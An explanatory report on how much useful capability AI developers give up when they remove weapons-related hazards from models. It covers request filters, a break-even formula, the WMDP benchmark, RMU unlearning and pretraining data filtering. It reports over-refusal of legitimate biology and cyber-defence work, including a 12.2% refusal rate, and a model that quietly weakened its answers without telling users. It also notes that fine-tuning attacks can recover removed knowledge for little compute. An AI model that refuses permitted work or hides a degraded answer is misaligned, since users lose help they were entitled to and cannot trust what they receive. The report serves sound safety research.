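# How Much Useful Capability Should Be Given Up to Remove a Hazard from an AI System

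## What is traded, and how to calculate a break-even rate

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out long tasks. The same knowledge in a model can be used to help or to harm. A model that can explain to a medical student how a virus escapes the immune system can also explain it to someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. The companies that build these models therefore try to remove dangerous capabilities or block access to them, which usually makes the models less useful for some harmless tasks too. People disagree about how much of this loss is acceptable, who should decide, and who should bear it.

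In June 2026 the US company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter meant to stop questions that could help someone build a biological weapon. At launch the filter caught almost every biology question, including those from students and from people asking what their lab results meant, and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected this to frustrate users and accepted it because misuse of the model in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". It narrowed the filter in August.

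Help with a weapon is a *hazard*, a capability or knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The student's missing answer is an example of *collateral capability loss*, the harmless capability that disappears or becomes harder to reach when a developer removes a hazard. The *exchange rate* is the amount of harmless capability given up per unit of hazard removed, such as the number of harmless questions blocked for each dangerous one stopped.

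The loss arises because so much knowledge is *dual use*, useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. No filter sorts such material perfectly. It can treat a harmless request as dangerous (a *false positive*) or let a dangerous one through (a *false negative*). Even without a filter, a model can decline a request it should answer, which researchers call *over-refusal*.

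### Loss in the model and loss from a filter

A developer can remove a hazard from the model itself by leaving the relevant texts out of the training data or by *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Every user then gets the same reduced model. A toxicologist with a good reason to ask cannot recover the knowledge by showing a licence, and the developer can restore it only with more training. The method is also imprecise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that changes made through training data control some capabilities better than others, and lists durability as an unsolved problem. If an attacker can easily reverse the change, the developer has given up useful capability in exchange for mostly false confidence.

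A filter leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. It is usually a *classifier*, a separate automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. Its main advantage is that someone can adjust it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests one that gives each request a score. The operator chooses the score at which blocking begins, and can send doubtful cases for another check instead of refusing them. An operator may also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. These probably harmless requests make up the classifier's *safety margin*.

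Developers can set the boundary differently for different users. Anthropic adjusts its classifiers partly according to what it calls account trust signals. *Vetted access* gives checked users a capability that stays blocked for everyone else. Neither approach works for a model with *open weights*, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Whoever downloads the model can run it without the filter, so its developer has only the blunt method.

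Training a model to refuse falls somewhere in between. The refusals are part of the model and apply to every user, but the knowledge is still there, and a differently worded request may bring it out.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer must either answer a request or block it. Let *p* be the probability that the request is dangerous, *H* the expected harm of answering a dangerous request, and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. *H* is the chance that answering a dangerous request leads to harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, so it already accounts for most dangerous requests coming to nothing. *H* and *B* must be in the same unit, such as money or lives.

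Answering costs *pH* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and so

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Research on medical decision-making uses the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although the rule is not widely used in clinical practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in which treatment is right when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). The letters change places in that version, where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one, but the arithmetic is the same. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a simple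 example. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a value from a decision. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk is in effect judging an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than a needless treatment. Similarly, a developer's choice of where to block reveals something about the value it places on *H*, even if it has never written that value down.

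Estimating the quantities takes judgement. For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring requests on five properties. Two concern potential harm, two concern the benefit to defenders (including how often legitimate users make such requests), and the last is technical complexity, which affects both sides. The policy that should follow from the scores depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate, so somebody still has to choose *H*.

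*B* is easier to change. A harmless user who is refused outright loses the whole value of the answer. With *fallback*, a blocked request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused, so the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. This lowers *B* and therefore the threshold, so a developer can justify blocking requests that are less likely to be dangerous. The weaker model may also give an attacker some help, in which case blocking prevents a little less than the full *H*, slightly offsetting the fall in the threshold. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a similar way to reduce *B* within a single model, which learns to answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail.

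Fallback preserves less usefulness when users aren't told about it. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release, after readers of its 319-page system card (the document describing a model's safety testing) found that the model would weaken its answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Someone who doesn't know an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere, which can leave them worse off than a refusal would.

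### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of requests that are dangerous, is one in a million. The developer can choose between two filters. The narrow filter stops 8 of the 10 dangerous requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. The broad filter stops the same 8 plus one more, but blocks 1% of harmless requests.

| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
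|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 8 | 9 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Average harmless blocks per stop | 1,250 | 11,111 |
| Harmless blocks for each additional stop | 1,250 | about 90,000 |
| Net gain if *H* = 20,000 *B* | 150,000 *B* | 80,000 *B* |
| Net gain if *H* = 100,000 *B* | 790,000 *B* | 800,000 *B* |

The narrow filter lets 99.9% of harmless requests through, but it still blocks 1,250 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. The base rate of dangerous requests is so low that even a 0.1% error rate on harmless ones produces far more false positives than true catches.

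Now suppose that answering one dangerous request is as bad as blocking 20,000 harmless ones. The broad filter is then better than no filter, because it blocks an average of 11,111 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. But it is worse than the narrow filter, because moving from narrow to broad stops only one more dangerous request and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones. This *marginal* rate, the number of extra harmless blocks per extra stop, is well above the 20,000 that would justify the change. The average is much lower because it includes the eight dangerous requests that the narrow filter also stops, with far fewer harmless blocks for each. The developer should choose the broad filter only when *H* is above about 90,000 *B*.

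The break-even rule gives the same answer. About one in 90,001 of the requests that only the broad filter blocks is dangerous, so blocking them makes sense only if *H* is more than 90,000 times *B*.

Falling back to a weaker model can reverse the choice. Suppose the weaker model preserves 80% of the value of a harmless answer and is no use to an attacker. The 90,000 extra blocks then lose as much value as 18,000 full refusals. That is less than 20,000, so the broad filter becomes worth having even though its error rates haven't changed.

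### What the rule leaves out

The example takes *H* as given, but nobody can estimate it with much confidence for the worst hazards. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a serious attempt for one scenario, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus and start an epidemic. If AI systems enabled a further 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range around the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If *H* in the invented example were uncertain in the same proportions around 20,000 *B*, it could be as low as about 1,700 *B*, where even the narrow filter is barely worthwhile, or above 400,000 *B*, where the broad one is an easy choice. Righetti presents such estimates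 as a way to help weigh the benefits and drawbacks of safeguards. They show which assumptions matter, but they don't settle where to put the boundary.

The probability *p* is also hard to know, because people with bad intentions can write ordinary-looking questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that in highly technical dual-use work a classifier cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent. The same sentence can have very different values of *p* depending on who sends it, and only information about the sender can distinguish these cases.

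The total number of harmless blocks also doesn't show who is affected. The narrow filter's 10,000 blocks are 0.1% of all traffic, but if they all fall on 1,000 toxicologists who send ten requests each, those toxicologists lose the service completely while the average user notices nothing. Real losses are concentrated in this way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of requests from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. A single value of *B* is misleading here because a vaccine researcher's blocked question may be worth thousands of homework questions.

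Finally, blocking a request prevents no harm if the person can get the same help elsewhere. *H* should therefore count only *uplift*, the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what other available sources give. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk this way, subtracting the risk that would exist without the safeguarded assistant from the risk with it in use. Substitutes are sometimes easy to find. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a routine laboratory question that open-weight models answered well.

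The argument that people can get a hazardous capability elsewhere is weaker than it looks, because every developer can make it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the only baseline. Each new release may add little to the risk from existing models while the total keeps growing, and nobody can effectively withdraw open weights after release.

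### Precaution, or proof first

Much of the disagreement over these trades comes down to what a developer should do while *H* is unknown.

On a precautionary view, it makes sense to block widely at first and relax as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because a developer can later loosen a filter that wrongly blocks students but can't undo an epidemic. Expert opinion gives this view some support. In the July 2025 survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

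A precautionary argument needs some ceiling on *H*, because without one it would justify shutting down the service. If *H* in the worked example were above about ten million *B*, the developer should block every request, even for recipes, to catch the one dangerous request that the broad filter misses. The argument also has to count the vaccine and treatment research that a biology filter obstructs, which may itself prevent catastrophes.

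The opposite starting point puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The losses from a restriction are certain and begin on the first day, whereas the harm it prevents is a projection, and experts can get projections badly wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The median forecasts were 27% and 12% respectively. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

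That is good evidence against a large effect on novices in mid-2025, but it amounts to about four successes against five, too few to rule out a modest one. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026 and about skilled users. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Demanding strict proof of a catastrophic hazard could mean waiting for a catastrophe, since that would be the most convincing proof, but trials like this one can provide evidence sooner. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat with newer models found a fivefold advantage for the novices using AI, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

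## Unlearning weapons-related knowledge: the WMDP benchmark

A developer who removes a hazard from the model itself needs to know how much hazardous knowledge was removed and how much harmless knowledge was lost with it. Researchers usually measure both with multiple-choice tests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test of hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with an unlearning method that they tried on three models. The method appears to remove very little general knowledge but a lot of harmless knowledge about virology and computer security.

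### What the questions measure

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

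The questions are a proxy because a public list of weapons instructions would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, resembles it or forms one component of it, and the question writers dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested a model on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as sensitive. It scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions track more dangerous knowledge, but the check did not cover cybersecurity.

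A WMDP score measures harm only indirectly. Li and colleagues expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge an attacker needs, but a model with a high score may be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. Applying the break-even rule would require knowing how much expected harm a WMDP point represents, which nobody has established.

Choosing the questions also meant judging what knowledge harmless users could do without. Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because removing it could hurt legitimate users. They included viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. They acknowledge the medical benefits but believe that wide public access to this information has little value and could do harm. A student of gene therapy might well disagree, but on this benchmark, removing the knowledge that student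 needs counts as removing a hazard.

Some of the questions may not test hazardous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them did not. If an unlearning method removes those answers along with the rest, about 16% of the apparent reduction in cybersecurity hazard is a loss of harmless knowledge.

### How RMU works

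The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), acts on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list at each layer, and later layers use the lists from earlier ones to produce an answer. RMU corrupts these numbers when the text is hazardous and tries to leave them unchanged when it isn't.

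The training uses two collections of text. The hazardous collection contains the biology papers that the question writers drew on, plus passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary collection comes from Wikipedia. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and train a second copy to make two quantities small:

*F* = average of ‖*a*(*t*) − *cu*‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous text

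*R* = average of ‖*a*(*t*) − *a*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of ordinary text

Here *a*(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* at one chosen layer of the copy being trained, and *a*₀(*t*) is the corresponding list in the frozen original. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance. The vector *u* is a randomly chosen, fixed direction, and *c* sets how far along it the target lies. Reducing *F* therefore moves the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target, usually so large that later layers cannot process it. Reducing *R* keeps the activations for ordinary text near their original values.

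The training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

*L* = *F* + *αR*

A larger weight *α* better preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text but removes less of the hazard. Li and colleagues chose an *α* of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the three models, so a change that adds one unit to *R* lowers the total only if it also reduces *F* by more than 1,200 units. They chose 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B.

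This has the form of an explicit exchange rate, but its units are squared distances between activations, which have no fixed relation to usefulness. The values also mean different things for different models, because the researchers set *c* to 6.5 for Zephyr and to 300 for the other two, which changes the scale of *F*.

The choice of text for *R* matters more than the weight *R* is given. *R* uses Wikipedia as its ordinary text, so nothing in the formula specifically protects knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, since training on text so close to the hazard risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. They accepted less protection for neighbouring subjects to remove more of the hazard.

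### The average rate and the nearby rate

Li and colleagues used MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to measure how much the models still knew after unlearning. *ICCU* (2026) describes MMLU as a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Two of those subjects, virology and computer security, are closely related to the hazardous knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

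| Score before → after RMU (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
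| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Zephyr's WMDP score fell by 32.5 points in biology and 15.8 in cybersecurity, an average of about 24, while its overall MMLU score fell by one point. It therefore lost about 0.04 points of general knowledge per point of hazardous knowledge removed. Three earlier methods that Li and colleagues also tested on Zephyr did much worse. By the same calculation, the best of them lowered MMLU by 0.56 points per WMDP point removed and the worst by about 3.

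The picture changes when only the nearby subjects count as the loss.

| Points lost per WMDP point removed | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Virology and computer security, averaged | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Virology, per point of WMDP biology | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Computer security, per point of WMDP cybersecurity | 1.27 | 1.84 | 1.04 |

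On Zephyr and Yi, RMU removed roughly one point of ordinary virology and security knowledge for every point of hazardous knowledge. For the two subjects together, that rate of loss is 17 to 23 times the rate for MMLU as a whole.

The figures for computer security understate how selective RMU was. Guessing scores 25%, and before RMU, Zephyr scored only 19 points above that on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, compared with 40 points above it on ordinary security knowledge. As a share of the score above guessing, RMU removed 83% of the hazardous knowledge and 50% of the ordinary knowledge.

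The same correction makes the biology result look worse. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-guessing score on hazardous biology and 97% on virology. Yi's virology score ended below the guessing level. Both models retained almost no virology knowledge for somebody studying viruses to use. Mixtral did better, losing 63% in virology against 82% in hazardous biology. Li and colleagues say that the method "unlearns too much".

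The overall MMLU score barely reflects any of this because it averages results across 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, a model that went from perfect marks to guessing in one of them would lose only 1.3 points overall. A one-point fall can therefore mean slight damage everywhere or the near-total loss of one field. Yet *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the research, lists MMLU and three other broad tests as the usual checks on usefulness and treats stable scores as a sign that a method has preserved usefulness.

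The average score is a reasonable guide for a homework assistant but nearly irrelevant for a hospital virology department. Li and colleagues propose vetted access to the original model for virologists and security professionals, who would then have the inconvenience of proving who they are.

The researchers used the chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

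### Holes that the tests miss

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model may still favour the right letter even if it can no longer write a coherent answer. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, asked for written answers instead, to find what they call knowledge holes. These are sensible questions that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answers do not depend on the material meant to be removed.

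The researchers built two sets of questions, one close to the removed material and one more distant from it. For the close set, they took keywords from the removed material and had a language model write questions around them. If the removed text described mixing chemicals for a bomb, for instance, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For the distant set, they trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail to answer, with the highest reward for a valid question that drew gibberish. An automated grader scored every answer from 1 to 10, where 1 typically meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer.

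Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. They used three, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, to remove 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons from Mistral-7B. LLMU and GAKL train the model to make the harmful text less likely, while NPOGD treats that text as examples of answers to avoid. All three also train on harmless text to limit the damage. For the fourth method, RMU, the researchers used the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

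| Method | Nearby questions with the lowest grade | Distant questions with the lowest grade | MMLU before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The original models got the lowest grade on none of the nearby questions and at most 1% of the distant ones. Ko and colleagues lead with two figures from different methods, 75.2% for nearby questions with GAKL and 98.7% for distant ones with RMU.

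The 98.7% failure rate comes from questions chosen because the model failed them, so it would be near 100% even if such failures were rare in normal use. The search program was rewarded for finding failures, and the researchers kept only the questions that earned the full reward. For RMU, they started with 1,627 such questions, discarded those that were invalid or overlapped with the removed material, and thinned out near-duplicates until 75 remained. The result does show that these failures exist and that a search can find dozens of different ones.

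For RMU, Ko and colleagues found that the distant questions were similar in meaning to the nearby ones, and they suggest that the search had stayed close to the removed subject. In one example, the unlearned model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

RMU's 45.7% rate of useless answers on nearby questions is a better guide to what a user might encounter, because the researchers generated those questions without reference to the unlearned model's failures. The figure is still rough, since the sampling error with 105 questions is about ten percentage points either way and a language model graded the answers. But the model gave useless answers to 48 harmless questions when its MMLU score had fallen by only 1.1 points, so the average score was badly misleading about its performance on such questions.

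Attempts to repair the damage faced the same trade-off. Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model in two ways on the questions it had failed. Both eliminated the lowest grades on nearby questions. In the first version, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10%, and a new search found more questions the model handled badly, with 65.5% of the newly found questions getting the lowest grade. The second version restored most of the model's usefulness, with only 15% of newly found questions getting the lowest grade, but 90% of its answers to the original harmful prompts were harmful again.

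They also added the known holes to the protected text and repeated the unlearning from the start three times, keeping harmful answers at zero. The share of nearby questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Protecting one set of harmless knowledge evidently moved some of the damage elsewhere.

### Newer methods and harder tests

Several papers published in 2026 report more selective methods. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, start from pairs of questions on the same technical topic, one hazardous and one harmless. They swap activations between the two to find the parts of the model that contribute most to the hazardous answer. They then change only those parts and steer the changes away from directions that ordinary tasks also use.

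On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average WMDP score across all three subjects from 62.1 to 38.9 and kept 95.8% of general usefulness. Gradient ascent, which trains the whole model to do worse on hazardous text, reached a similar WMDP score of 39.8 but kept only 87.4%. Results on two other models were similar.

Das and Roy also varied how much of the model the method could change, so the usefulness lost per WMDP point removed can be calculated for each increase. When the method could edit 1% of the parameters in the selected parts, the WMDP score fell to 41.2 and usefulness to 96.1%, a loss of about 0.2 percentage points of usefulness per WMDP point. Going from 1% to 5% removed only another 2.4 WMDP points and lowered usefulness by a further 4.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 per point, roughly ten times the earlier rate. As with the narrow and broad filters in the worked example, usefulness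 falls much faster as the last part of the hazard is removed.

Among the settings that achieved at least 90% of the greatest forgetting they had observed, the researchers chose the one that preserved the most usefulness. In effect, they were willing to leave up to a tenth of the achievable removal undone to spare harmless capability. The 90% threshold is a judgement, and a developer more worried about the hazard could reasonably set it higher.

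Part of the loss may be unavoidable. Das and Roy measured the overlap between the directions a model uses for hazardous answers and those it uses for ordinary tasks, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and found values from about 0.19 to 0.32. The two kinds of knowledge are separable enough for a careful method to help, but removing much of the hazardous knowledge will probably damage some of what they share.

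The 95.8% is also an average, over five broad tests. Das and Roy give no separate score for subjects such as virology, so their result doesn't show whether the method fixes RMU's problem there. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also gives no separate subject scores. It reports that Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 43.1 to 26.5 while MMLU fell from 58.9 to 58.1. That is a loss of about 0.05 MMLU points per WMDP point, similar to RMU's average rate. This method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves its parameters unchanged, so it is closer to a filter than to removal.

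Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, come closer to measuring the loss on nearby topics. They reran RMU on Zephyr and measured usefulness on MMLU, focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The MMLU score fell from 60.8 to 42.4 while the average WMDP score fell from 54.5 to 35.6. The model lost 0.98 MMLU points for each WMDP point removed, almost the same as the rate of 0.96 for nearby topics from the 2024 scores.

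Their own method confines its changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. With the better of its two versions on Zephyr, a specialist still loses 0.58 points for each point of hazardous knowledge removed, about 40% less than with RMU. This is a real improvement if it holds up, but the method's inventors ran the comparison, and their version of RMU removed less hazardous knowledge than the one in the 2024 experiments.

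On Yi-34B, Wang and colleagues report MMLU scores for the original model and for RMU that match the all-subject scores from 2024. The apparent rate of capability loss drops again, to 0.09 for RMU and 0.06 for the new method. The reported rate depends far more on which MMLU subjects are tested than on which of the two methods is used.

Other researchers have begun to change what they measure. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) compares methods over their whole range of settings, showing how the loss of usefulness grows as each method removes more knowledge, although it still measures usefulness for WMDP by the overall MMLU score. *RA$^2$* (2026) explicitly aims to preserve knowledge closely related to the removed material. All the experiments described here used fairly small open models, and we don't know how well the rates apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

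Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, comparing six unlearning methods on three models. They scored each method on how much target knowledge it removed, how well the removal resisted attempts at recovery, and how much general reasoning ability survived. No method did well on all three measures. On one of the models, PALU removed 93% of the target knowledge and resisted recovery well, but the model kept only half of its reasoning score. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge.

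These tests covered general facts and the contents of the Harry Potter books. Weapons-related knowledge could be easier to isolate because it is more specialised, or harder because it depends on so much ordinary science. The 2024 virology scores suggest it is harder. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about the methods than about how much useful capability is lost by removing any particular hazard.

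People with enough skill and access can sometimes recover knowledge that an unlearning method appeared to remove, which makes the tradeoff worse. On Zephyr, RMU removed about 23 points of nearby knowledge along with 24 points of hazardous knowledge. If an attacker could recover half of the hazardous knowledge, the model would have lost nearly two points of nearby knowledge, instead of about one, for each point of hazardous knowledge kept from that attacker.

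## Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that already has it, but some of that knowledge seems to survive. A developer can instead delete the hazardous text before training begins, so that an attacker has to teach the model the knowledge rather than uncover it. But if the developer deletes harmless documents by mistake, every later user loses what the model would have learned from them.

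### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed public tests of this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in which documents the researchers had deleted from the training data. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific papers and exam-style questions.

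The filtering had up to two stages. The first flagged any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. Searching for terms takes little computation, but the list included "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "memory b cells", so it also flagged a lot of ordinary medical text. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared those it rated harmless. Even with both stages used throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

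The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak filter" did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it deleted 4.96% of documents.

The blocklist caught many harmless documents. On a labelled test set it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were hazardous. The share of false positives was probably higher in real use, because over a third of the test set was hazardous, far more than in ordinary web text. Another of the models gives a rough idea of how much higher. For that model, the researchers filtered the data for every training stage with both the blocklist and the classifier, and set the classifier to delete only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not. It deleted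 0.94% of the documents in the main training stage. If the classifier was about right, roughly eight of every nine documents that the blocklist alone deleted were harmless.

| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

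The hazardous questions come from WMDP, excluding those that models could answer from the options alone and those that make no sense without the options. Each model was tested with the options shown and with them hidden, and guessing scores 25% either way. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but when the options were shown, their lead over guessing was half the unfiltered model's or slightly more.

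Averaged over the two versions, the weak filter removed 9.3 points of hazardous knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points, or about 0.01 points per point removed. The strong filter removed 9.8 points and lowered MMLU by 1.7, or 0.18 per point removed. Going from weak to strong therefore removed another half a point of hazardous knowledge but lost 1.6 points of general knowledge, which is more than three points lost per extra point removed. This comparison is shaky because each column describes a single trained model. With the weak filter, the score on one general test, predicting the last word of a passage, rose by seven points for no obvious reason, so a difference of one or two points may be luck.

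EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research organisation that led the project, concludes from such results that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may be true for the average user. The experiment shows little about the effect on specialists, because the researchers tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the hazard. Unlearning did some of its worst damage in virology, and a filter that deletes papers about inactivated vaccines very probably weakened the model's knowledge of the subject too.

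### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens). The filtered models regained some knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of these safeguards, trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. It failed quickly even when the further training used only harmless Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles had no effect on the filtered models.

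The protection looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text would be the main obstacle and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The estimates are compatible because they cover different expenses. The filter is a serious barrier to someone who doesn't know which papers matter or how to train a model, but only a minor one to a trained biologist working with a competent programmer.

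Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against a model that had both further training and the abstract.

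A model with a search tool could look up much of what the filter removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that this gives an attacker limited help, since anyone who can search for a paper can read it without a model. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may find a virology paper and understand none of it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

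### Anthropic's choice of cut-off

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring how harmful a document is, which included matching it against a list of names and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge it by written rules. They had no labelled documents to test the scorers on, so they used language models to write some.

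Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the invented documents but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so a much smaller model did the scoring. The researchers also tried using Claude to check the small model's choices. The resulting filter did not reduce the model's hazardous knowledge, and its score on that measure rose slightly. Performance on invented documents was evidently a poor predictor of how well a filter would work on real ones.

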